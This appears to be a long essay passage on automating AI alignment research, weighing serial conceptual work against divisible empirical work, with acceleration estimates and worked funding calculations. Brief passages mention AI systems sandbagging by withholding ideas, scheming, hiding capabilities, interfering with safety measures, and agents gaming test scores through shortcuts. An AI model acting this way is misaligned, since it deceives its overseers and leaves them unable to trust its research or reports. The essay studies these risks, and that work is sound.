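OpenAI turned the idea into a programme in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured.

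The team planned to begin with supervision and testing. It wanted AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for its causes inside a model. Much of this work divides easily, but the team chose it because nobody could trust an automated researcher without some way to check it.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike, who later joined Anthropic, said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power. The programme ended long before any AI system could do the research the team planned to automate, so its end is poor evidence about whether automated alignment research can work. It does show that such research has to compete with a company's other uses for computing power.

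### What the companies would automate first

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI still wants a full automated researcher and hopes to have one by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue, often with several agents working for them at once.

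The company reasons that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That is plausible for work like the ten testers', which consists largely of well-defined tasks, but less obvious for work like that of the researcher defining a goal, who spent most of her week deciding what the task was.

Anthropic has started with alignment failures that can be scored, as in its two experiments with teams of agents. A score lets the company see whether the agents are making progress and makes sabotage harder to hide. In 2025, Anthropic thought that models able to automate much of AI research might be only a couple of years away. It pointed out that if people come to rely on automated alignment research, these models will carry out the first projects on which safety depends. It therefore wanted to study soon whether they might interfere with safety measures or hide what they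 can do.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan puts more weight on automating the judging, using scalable oversight methods such as debate. Models aligned this way can then help supervise and align their successors.

OpenAI begins with tasks that people can specify, Anthropic with tasks that people can score, and Google DeepMind with the problem of supervision. None of the three gives divisibility as its reason. But once a task has a clear description and a score, a company can put another hundred agents on it by paying for the computing power. A plan that starts with checkable work will therefore tend to add the most labour to work that divides easily, whether or not the company intended this. Long chains of checkable experiments are an exception, since an automated intern could carry out one such chain as readily as a hundred unrelated tasks.

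### Carlsmith's two steps

Carlsmith gives the fullest argument for starting with checkable research. He adopts Leike's idea of an alignment MVP and defines it as AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because people who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. Since human researchers are slow and scarce, they may not have time to do all the work themselves once AI is speeding up AI development.

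His first step is to automate research that experiments or proofs can check. Physicists and biologists have good records of telling sound results from unsound ones, and companies have strong commercial reasons to make AI useful in such fields. The second is to use a huge amount of this research to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work, and then to automate the conceptual work too.

Carlsmith suggests experiments for the second step. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialities can reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people notice the mistakes. For forecasting, they could ask a model about events that happened after its training data ended.

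Another approach is to evaluate the AI researcher instead of its research. Suppose physics problems come in three levels of difficulty, and people can check answers only at the first two. They could train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result to estimate how far to trust it on the third. Many teams could run such experiments in parallel.

The argument would be circular if building an AI system that does conceptual alignment research required most of that research to be finished already. Carlsmith thinks it probably doesn't, just as people could build an AI physicist without first doing a great deal of physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't test, but he expects that getting from there to a safe superintelligence will need such advances. His plan therefore leaves much of the conceptual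 work until later because it is hard to evaluate, not because it is hard to divide.

### Can better checking find missing ideas?

The suggested experiments mostly test whether people can recognise good or bad work. The reader who brought up neurotransmitters raised a different problem, which is that nobody can check an AI's report that a paper is missing nothing. This matters for the second step because a conceptual project can stall for lack of an idea, even if its reviewers are good at rejecting bad ones.

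Another participant in that discussion proposed two easier standards. The first is that the AI should raise the considerations it is aware of. The second is that it should not be much worse than human researchers at raising important ones. Researchers could partly test the second standard by giving people and AI systems old papers whose flaws became known later, and counting how many of those flaws each group finds. The test would leave out any flaw that nobody has found yet.

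Researchers can estimate how many undiscovered flaws remain with a method ecologists use to measure animal populations. Ecologists catch animals twice and count how many turn up both times, and software engineers have used the same method to estimate undiscovered bugs. Suppose human experts find 40 flaws in a set of conceptual papers, and an AI system working separately finds 60, including 30 of the experts' 40. The AI has found three quarters of the experts' flaws. If it finds the same share of all flaws, there are 80 in total. The experts and the AI have found 70 between them, so about ten are left.

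The estimate is reliable only if the experts and the AI miss flaws independently. An AI system that learned from human writing will probably miss some of the same flaws as the experts, in which case more flaws remain than estimated. It might also deliberately withhold ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith is more hopeful about getting checkable research than conceptual research out of a scheming model.

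Better evaluation should therefore help researchers reject bad definitions sooner, but it gives them much less reason to expect that an AI will come up with the next definition. A safety assessment would still require someone to combine many results, and Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to mislead people at that step even if no AI is scheming.

### More workers and faster workers

AI can supply more workers, faster workers, or both. Running more copies of an agent gets through a project's total work sooner but leaves its span, the longest chain of dependent steps, unchanged. Agents with higher serial speed shorten the span because they complete those steps faster.

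Take a problem that requires twelve years of dependent thinking. A thousand agents working at human speed still need twelve years, while a single agent that thinks ten times as fast needs 1.2. If two of the twelve years are experiments or training runs that can't go any faster, the ten years of thinking shrink to one, and the project takes three. In general, the time needed is

(years of thinking ÷ speed) + years of experiments.

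| Who does the work | Years, if all twelve are thinking | Years, if two of the twelve are experiments |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at human speed | 12 | 12 |
| A thousand agents at human speed | 12 | 12 |
| One agent at ten times human speed | 1.2 | 3 |
| One agent at a hundred times human speed | 0.12 | 2.1 |

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster agents as well as the gain from more agents. No agent can finish the second project in less than two years, however fast it thinks.

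Conceptual research gains the least from extra copies of an AI system, but it could gain the most from speed because it seldom has to wait for an experiment. Carlsmith mentions this as one reason conceptual research might be easier to automate than empirical research. If AI systems can do the thinking well, that would reverse the usual expectation that automation helps experimenters most.

People would still have to judge the results. If the twelve-year chain has 24 steps and the agent waits a month for a verdict on each, the waiting adds two years and the project takes 3.2 years instead of 1.2. Carlsmith suggests that the AI could keep working while people review its work and step in only when they find a problem. The agent would finish a step about every 18 days, so two reviewers taking alternate steps could keep up. A rejected step would waste about a month of the agent's work, which is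 probably a small loss. If the reviewers rejected only a few steps, the project would take little more than 1.2 years.

That arrangement assumes that a reviewer can understand a step in a month, but someone judging the twentieth definition in a series may first have to learn the other nineteen. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay also argued that if the process still needs people, a company can't quickly turn large amounts of computing power into alignment research, which is the plan's main attraction. The example supports this argument only when the AI has to wait for the people.

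### How limits on parallel work could slow AI research

Once AI can do AI research, better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Trammell expects a limit on how many researchers can be useful at once, which the usual models of this process leave out.

He calls the tools and methods that raise this limit "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for running agents in teams, for example, lets one project use more computing power. Research output depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for dividing and combining their work. In Jones's formula, this roughly means replacing L, the number of researchers, with the smaller of L and a ceiling P. If a company has a million agents but its tools can coordinate only 10,000, adding agents achieves nothing, but doubling P doubles the useful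 workforce.

What follows depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are improving, progress still accelerates explosively, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may bring a higher growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

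Trammell thinks some kind of explosion is still likely. But he argues that nobody can forecast its timing from past growth alone, and that economists have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

Researchers can't get around the limit by running every possible experiment at once and keeping the best result, because there are far too many to run. Trammell gives the example of a model with ten trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion possible models. With today's technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all. Researchers therefore have to choose their experiments, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results.

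Each experiment also takes time to run, because many of its calculations must wait for the results of others. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens a single experiment. Running experiments takes up the two years in the example that faster thinking doesn't reduce.

Trammell also describes gains besides those from having more workers. Each copy of an AI system may become a better researcher than the last, and much sooner than a person could. Developers may also learn to make copies that differ from one another more than human colleagues do, which would make independent attempts more worthwhile.

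His analysis concerns AI research in general. A limit on parallel work would slow both alignment and capabilities research, so what matters for safety is which has the lower limit. Suppose a company gives 10,000 agents to each, and capabilities research can use all of them but alignment research can use only 1,000. This equal split would then widen the gap between the two. Carlsmith hopes that automated alignment research can keep pace with automated capabilities research, which will be harder if alignment work is less easily divided.

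### How much AI has sped up research so far

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

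Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the public evidence for this estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

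If overall progress has doubled, AI must have multiplied what researchers get done by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation goes roughly as follows:

1. AI models improve because developers use more computing power and because they find better algorithms. If each normally accounts for half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to triple to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty about the size and causes of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
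2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't change, the speedup is the square root of the increase in labour. Two to three times the progress therefore requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so it takes even more labour to keep going at the new rate. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

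Anthropic staff, asked informally, put the figure at about twelve. Other estimates are lower. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's assessment, gives a best guess of about 1.55.

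The disagreement is mostly about how much AI helps researchers, and less about how much that help speeds up AI progress. The Redwood post estimates that a fourfold gain would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. By Cotra's method, quadrupling labour would double the speed of algorithmic progress. Overall progress would then be 1.5 times as fast if algorithms normally account for half of it, or 1.67 times as fast if they account for two thirds.

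Cotra says we should picture a tenfold speedup as researchers living through ten days for every day in the outside world, rather than as ten times as many researchers. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much however many people it hired. The Redwood post likewise uses the term "serial labor acceleration".

These comparisons measure how much work gets done, not how the AI helps. A researcher with twenty agents running twenty experiments might achieve as much in a month as one who thinks ten times as fast. But if a problem took twelve years of thinking in which each step depended on the last, the faster thinker would finish in 1.2 years, while the researcher with agents would save almost no time. METR's estimate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of help, and Anthropic's agents probably provide some of each.

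An experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* comes closer to measuring serial work. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. An agent that can choose its own next step doesn't have to wait for a person between steps. But the steps came from the company's everyday research, which probably includes few attempts to define a goal.

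### Do these figures say anything about alignment?

METR's estimate measures capabilities progress, specifically how fast models gain abilities at well-specified tasks. Empirical alignment research must get some of the same help, because it uses similar code and experiments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop capabilities progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. Alignment may still have bottlenecks, because people have to agree on what they are trying to measure.

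Theoretical work could in principle benefit more than these figures suggest, because a theorist who needs no experiments would get the full benefit of a tenfold gain in labour, not just its square root. But much of the evidence for that gain comes from research that is mostly coding and running experiments, and AI may help far less with theoretical tasks such as choosing between two definitions.

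The other widely reported figure covers an even broader range of work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes the company's estimate for August 2026, up from below 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If alignment made up a tenth of the total, the 26% could mean either that Claude led all of the alignment work and 18% of the rest, or that it led none of the alignment work and 29% of the rest.

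Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure along with measurements of how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates its computing power. The allocation matters for alignment because the Superalignment team's trouble could recur. A company whose agents can do both alignment and capabilities research has to decide how many to take off capabilities work, which pays for the computing power.

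Anthropic doesn't assume that alignment research will keep up with AI development. The Decoder reports that when the company describes a future in which AI fully automates its own improvement, it is least certain about whether anyone can solve the alignment problem. It worries that rare failures could build up across generations of models, becoming more frequent and less well understood. It also wants the world to be able to slow or pause AI development so that alignment research can catch up. It would need that option less if it expected automation to speed up both equally.

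## Whether the preference is justified

Funders and AI companies may have good reasons to favour work that divides easily. Such work can absorb a much larger budget. *The Sweet Lesson*, a 2025 post, treats the ability to absorb resources as a requirement. It builds on computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods built on human insight. The post concludes that safety methods should improve with computing power too. For example, a longer debate should make people more confident that they are encouraging honesty.

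Divisible work can also finish before a near deadline. If dangerous AI is five years away, sequential research that takes twelve years will contribute only what it produces in the first five. Many results of divisible work are easy to check, so a funder soon learns which grants were mistakes.

Mistakes are likely when people do research long before they need it. In 2014 the philosopher Toby Ord called this problem nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, then discover that another kind mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. A theorist who began a twelve-year programme in 2014 had to choose its direction several years before the first large language models, while a funder of four-year projects could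 have changed course twice in the same period.

### Why serial work might come first

Most divisible work can wait, because delaying it won't hold up the rest of the research and it will probably get cheaper. Suppose a set of experiments costs $10 million today and AI halves the cost every year. In five years the same experiments will cost about $310,000. But if nobody starts on a chain of definitions during those five years, every step will still remain to be done.

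Somebody else may also pay for the divisible work. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* (2026) expects AI companies to direct most of the AI labour in early automated research, and to give more of it to problems whose value their staff can easily see. Its extreme example is infra-Bayesianism, an abstract mathematical theory of how agents can learn about a world too complicated for them to model. According to the post, companies would be unlikely to devote all their automated research to this theory even if it were the best route to alignment. The post recommends looking for related problems that companies would accept. An outside funder could instead pay for the work that companies are least likely to choose.

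Ord also gave the argument for starting serial work early. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they can start the next, and deep research on a new risk may have just as many stages. But he was least sure of this consideration. The examples he knew from business covered a couple of years at most, and he could not tell how far ahead such research needs to start.

Ajeya Cotra led Open Philanthropy's technical safety grantmaking in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with her. Robert Wiblin's summary says she thinks people should use the time before AI automates AI research for things that inherently take a long time. Most of the foundation's technical safety funding in 2024 went to evaluations, so either she came to this view later or it is hard to act on.

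*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) gives another reason not to leave the hard thinking for later. Suppose human understanding counts for 10 units and AI labour for 100. If the two add, one more unit of human understanding raises the total from 110 to 111. If AI labour is useful only to the extent that people can direct and judge it, the two multiply, and the extra unit raises the total from 1,000 to 1,100. One reader replied that better methods of supervising AI would help more than expertise in any one problem, because everyone could use them. The author doubted that anyone could tell how safe those methods were without more fundamental research.

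None of this applies to work that people need now. If a company plans to release a model next month, nobody can postpone testing it until AI makes tests cheaper, even if the testing is easy to divide among many workers.

### Two programmes and three deadlines

A simple example shows how these considerations trade off. A funder wants to support a divisible programme that takes four years and a serial programme that takes twelve, but can start only one now and must wait five years to start the other. The divisible programme is enough by itself with probability q. The serial programme is not enough by itself, but the two together always are. The deadline is 5 years away with probability 0.5, 15 years away with probability 0.3, and 30 years away with probability 0.2.

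If the serial programme starts now, it finishes in year 12, and the divisible programme runs from year 5 to year 9. If the divisible programme starts now, it finishes in year 4, and the serial programme runs from year 5 to year 17. The chance of success for each deadline is then:

| Deadline | Probability | Serial programme first | Divisible programme first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.5 | 0 (neither is ready) | q (only the divisible one is ready) |
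| 15 years | 0.3 | 1 (both are ready) | q (only the divisible one is ready) |
| 30 years | 0.2 | 1 (both are ready) | 1 (both are ready) |

Starting with the serial programme succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. Starting with the divisible programme succeeds with probability 0.5q + 0.3q + 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8q. The two probabilities are equal when 0.8q = 0.3, so q = 0.375. The funder should start with the divisible programme if q, its chance of being enough, is greater than 0.375.

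The 30-year deadline makes no difference to the choice, since both orders then succeed. For deadlines in general, starting with the serial programme helps only if the deadline falls between years 12 and 17, when that programme will be ready only if it started now. Starting with the divisible programme helps only if the deadline falls between years 4 and 9. The break-even value of q is therefore

P(12 to 17) / (P(4 to 9) + P(12 to 17)),

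where P is the probability that the deadline falls between those years.

The formula also works with a real forecast instead of the invented deadlines. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting powerful AI soon. Kokotajlo gives a 35% chance that AI will match top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks during the next US presidential term, which begins in January 2029. He gives 13% to the term after that and 24% to all later dates, with more than a tenth of the total falling after 2050. Spreading the probability evenly within each period and counting from the end of 2026 puts about 27% between years 4 and 9 and about 5% between years 12 and 17, which lowers the break-even value to about 0.16.

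Ord's own forecast is for a slightly different threshold and is even more spread out. Its median is 2038, with a 10% chance that the threshold is reached in less than three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a hundred. A smooth curve fitted to those figures gives a break-even value of about a quarter. On either forecast, the funder should start with the divisible programme unless that programme is quite unlikely to be enough.

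Now suppose AI makes serial work four times as fast from year 5. If the divisible programme goes first, the serial one starts in year 5 and takes three years, so both are ready in year 8. The funder then also succeeds if the deadline is 15 years, and the probability of success rises to 0.5q + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 + 0.5q. Starting with the serial programme still gives 0.5, because a speed-up that begins in year 5 is too late for a five-year deadline. Putting the divisible programme first is now better whenever q is above zero, and equally good when q is zero.

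A much smaller speedup would also be enough to meet the 15-year deadline. A serial programme that starts in year 5 has ten years left, so it needs to go only 1.2 times as fast. But the divisible programme is the right choice for every deadline only if serial work becomes three times as fast, so that both programmes are ready by year 9 in either order.

### What the calculation leaves out

The example assumes that the serial programme always produces the concepts people need, but it could fail or spend twelve years going in the wrong direction. Let r be the probability that it works, and suppose that if it doesn't, success depends entirely on the divisible programme. The chance of success when both programmes are finished is then r + (1 − r)q instead of 1. Without any help from AI, the break-even value of q becomes 0.3r/(0.5 + 0.3r), which is 0.23 if r is 0.5 and 0.15 if r is 0.3. This value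 falls as the serial programme becomes less likely to work, so doing the divisible programme first is justified at lower values of q.

However, an unfinished serial programme may still be useful. One contributor to an online discussion of automated research argued that people could hand even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to a capable AI system, which would otherwise have to rely more on its own judgement about what to study. In the table, such a programme has no value until year 12.

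The divisible programme could also bring the deadline closer. Soares objects that much current alignment research makes AI more capable. If the divisible programme does this, producing its four years of results would take away some of the time that the serial programme needs.

The most artificial assumption is that the funder can start only one programme. Three theorists at $200,000 a year each would cost $7.2 million over twelve years, less than a twentieth of Resolution's grant. A funder who starts both programmes now succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5q, the same as when AI speeds up serial work. If q is 0.3, that is 65%, compared with 50% for starting with the serial programme and 44% for starting with the divisible one. A large funder therefore shouldn't worry much about how it splits its budget between the two kinds of work, but it should worry if good serial programmes can't start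 at all. The most likely reasons for that are a shortage of people to run them or of grantmakers to assess them.

### Where the researchers disagree

Soares would put q close to zero. He expects AI systems' abilities to improve suddenly at some point, in what he calls a "sharp left turn", after which the methods that had kept them safe would stop working. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to have children but did not stop them from inventing birth control. He strongly supports interpretability but expects it to help some other plan more than to solve the problem.

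With q at zero, starting with the serial programme gives a 50% chance of success and starting with the divisible one gives 20%. But if AI later makes serial work four times as fast, both orders give 50%. Soares's conclusion therefore also requires that AI cannot give this help in time. He makes the related point, about eliciting latent knowledge, that an AI system that could decode the unfamiliar concepts of a very capable AI might itself have to be too capable to trust.

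Carlsmith relies more on the speedup than on a high value of q, since his plan leaves much of the conceptual work to AI systems that would do it faster than people. He sets no balance between empirical and conceptual research, and thinks each can support the other. He also warns against starting to automate too early, since people might spend months on something that a slightly better model would have made easy. In a reply to a comment on his essay, Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research may well be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, the deadline in the example could arrive before the speedup.

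Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, would also give q a low value, though his complaint is about easy problems, not divisible ones. He says that theorists are not the only people who make progress on the hard problems. As a remedy, he wants to recruit people with about the technical ability of a recent physics PhD and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. A funder who accepted this would change who gets the grants before changing the order of the programmes.

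Africa largely avoids the choice between divisible and serial research. In March 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within six to twelve months. He therefore advises grantmakers to fund open-ended technical work and formalization, and to stop funding execution. He argues that as execution gets cheaper, people who are good at choosing a direction become more valuable, because each of them can direct more work. If agents run the divisible programme, people can start the serial one immediately, which again gives 0.5 + 0.5q.

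Africa expected AI to make formalization only about twice as fast over the following eighteen months. In the example, even that would meet the 15-year deadline after a late start, since the serial programme would run from year 5 to year 11. But he calls the quantitative evidence about formalization thin, and doubling the speed of one kind of task may not halve the length of a whole programme. He also thought AI would take six to twelve months longer to automate well-defined theory than experiments, which would keep human theorists essential for longer. The proofs that AI systems produced that autumn suggest any such delay was short.

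Wen and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the nine-agent experiment. They point out that well-specified problems take researchers' time away from vaguer and riskier ideas, which need human judgement most. If agents take over the well-specified problems, researchers have more time for those ideas. On this view, automating divisible work first helps serial work.

How much it helps depends on what people do with the time it saves. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of the week on well-specified problems and 20% on vague ones. Handing over all the well-specified problems would leave the whole week for the vague ones, five times as much as before. But Wen and colleagues also expect designing tests that agents can't game to become the main bottleneck. If this takes half the time saved, the researcher has 60% of the week for vague problems, three times as much as before.

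Their experiment shows that designing tests can be a lot of work. They built three sets of problems and tried to remove every shortcut, but let the agents compete for scores on only one set. On the mathematics problems, for example, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, so it could score well without learning from the weak teacher. Researchers with free time also may not choose the vague problems. Wentworth's Carol, who goes back to an easier question within seconds of seeing a hard one, might use the time to design another benchmark.

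### Buying time for serial work

What a funder should do depends heavily on whether money can speed up serial work at all. In the example, a serial programme that starts in year 5 misses the 15-year deadline by only two years. If assistants could take over two years' worth of coding, algebra and reading, the programme would be ready in time without any help from AI. A funder who believes this can offer theorists programmers, tutors and computing power, and can justify starting a little late.

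If money can't shorten a sequence of research steps, the best a funder can do is start it early and avoid interrupting it. Suppose a twelve-year programme has an 80% chance of winning each grant renewal. With one-year grants, it needs eleven renewals, and its chance of completing the twelve years is 0.8^11, or about 9%. With four-year grants, it needs two, and its chance is 64%. Short grants also encourage researchers to choose questions that will produce presentable results within the year.

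A long grant protects a bad programme as much as a good one. A funder can limit the damage by asking at each review which ideas the researchers have rejected and why, instead of counting papers. The researcher who spent a week defining a goal had no usable result by Tuesday evening, but she could have explained why her first definition was wrong.

Independent attempts reduce the risk of choosing the wrong direction. If each serial programme has a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one of five unrelated programmes works is 83%. In the example without AI, this raises the break-even value of q from 0.15 to 0.33, almost as high as if the serial work were certain to succeed. Five programmes of three theorists each would cost $36 million over twelve years. A large funder could afford that, but finding fifteen suitable theorists with five different ideas would be harder.

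Uncertainty about when AI risk will arrive complicates the choice between long grants and quick results. Ord relayed his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that if a risk arrives early, fewer people will have worked on it by then, so each person's work counts for more. This is a reason to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would suggest. But in 2026 Ord thought that people already working on the transition to advanced AI were hedging strongly against an early arrival, and might even be betting on it. He lists foundational research among the things that can be very valuable if there turns out to be more time.

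### Judging conceptual proposals

A funder who wants to support serial work still has to choose among programmes. Bowkis and colleagues class this choice as one of the fuzzy tasks that people are bad at judging, because it involves deciding whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly weak record of evaluating conceptual research. He cites a remark by Yudkowsky that effective altruists, who supply much of the field's money and staff, had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano. People couldn't settle which of them was right, even though both men were honest and available to answer questions.

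Funders may not have to settle such disputes to make good grants. Carlsmith points out that analytic philosophers rarely agree on the answers to big questions but agree reasonably well on which arguments are new or forceful. A panel might therefore recognise a capable theorist without knowing whether their theory is correct. Wentworth's proposal to recruit people with a physicist's skills also depends on judging the person more than the idea.

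Experts can misjudge ideas even when a problem is well specified. Wen and colleagues report that their agents succeeded with many approaches the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers learned of their mistakes within hours because the approaches were scored, but a grantmaker who turns down a good approach to defining goals may never learn that it was good.

A little skill at choosing would still be valuable. Suppose one conceptual proposal in ten is good and a funder supports ten. Choosing at random gives about a 65% chance that at least one is good. If reviewers can choose well enough that one in five of the proposals they pick is good, the chance rises to 89%. Funders who trust their judgement can make a few large, long grants. Those who don't would do better to make many smaller grants to people who disagree with each other, and to pay some of them to look for mistakes in the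 others' work.

### Where new concepts come from

The case for funding serial work separately also assumes that experiments won't supply the missing concepts. Carlsmith asks how much of the research needed to build rockets or nuclear reactors was conceptual work that nobody could check by experiment or mathematics. He accepts that making superintelligence safe will take a much deeper understanding than anyone has now. But physicists reached a deep understanding with theories they could test, and he suspects that a theory with no testable consequences would be less useful.

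A reader of Soares's 2022 post made the related objection that giving priority to serial work assumes somebody knows which serial work matters. People may have to learn this from divisible research, in which case starting with divisible research would make the serial work more likely to go in the right direction.

Interpretability research is a cautionary example, however. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* says that researchers could get impressive-looking results from methods that accounted for 40% to 60% of what a model was doing in some case, by one common measure. What matters for safety may show up only in explanations that account for about 99%. Researchers could have run hundreds more experiments that raised the figure a little without asking whether it was the right figure to raise. The field changed course, partly because other researchers criticised it. Both the experiments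 and the criticism were probably necessary, since the critics needed results to criticise.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe and that people will need several layers of protection, which weakens the case for waiting for one deep theory. But it also predicts no clear gap between when AI can do expert research and when companies use powerful AI agents everywhere. If that is right, people can't count on AI to finish the serial work before they need it.

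Even a funder who thinks the concepts will come from experiments should not fund only large batches of them, because experiments designed at the same time can't take account of one another's results. The funder could also support chains of experiments in which each result determines the next, and pay the researchers to spend time working out what the results mean.

### Paying for precise questions

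Funders who doubt that experiments will supply the concepts can pay people to turn vague worries into precise questions. A reply to *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* recommends three kinds of work before AI takes over most research. The first is supervision methods that make it safe to use AI researchers. The second is work that will be hard to speed up with AI, such as very conceptual research and policy. The third is problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones that AI can solve quickly, such as those in the Alignment Research Center's theoretical work.

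Mathematics has a useful precedent. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, some stated ambiguously. Thomas Bloom collected nearly 1,000 on a website and, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), worked out the most sensible version of each unclear one. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 of the listed problems went from "open" to "solved", though in some cases someone had only rediscovered or checked an old proof. People who had never met could work on the problems separately because Bloom had already decided what the questions were.

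AI has since made precise questions much more valuable. Willison (2026) quotes a warning by Terence Tao that AI is using up good open problems faster than people can replace them. Even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort. Tao fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising ideas. In alignment, such an effort would be welcome, and a funder could try to attract one by publishing a well-stated question.

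Thousands of agents might then answer the wrong question. Africa thinks AI can already suggest twenty ways to formalize a worry, but a person still has to judge which one captures what matters. A funder could therefore pay one team to write the question and another to look for answers that satisfy its wording but miss its purpose. If the question were how to define a goal, the second team might submit the mouse that always runs away from the cheese and still gets full marks. The first team would then have to accept that answer or change the question, and could do so before anyone spent computing power on the question.

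Africa also thinks that new ways to check alignment claims, such as tools that quickly derive testable predictions from a formalization, would help more than anything else. With them, researchers could discard a bad definition after a day of experiments instead of a month of argument. Building such tools is mostly technical work that many people and agents could share, so it is one of the few ways a funder could use a large budget to shorten a serial programme.
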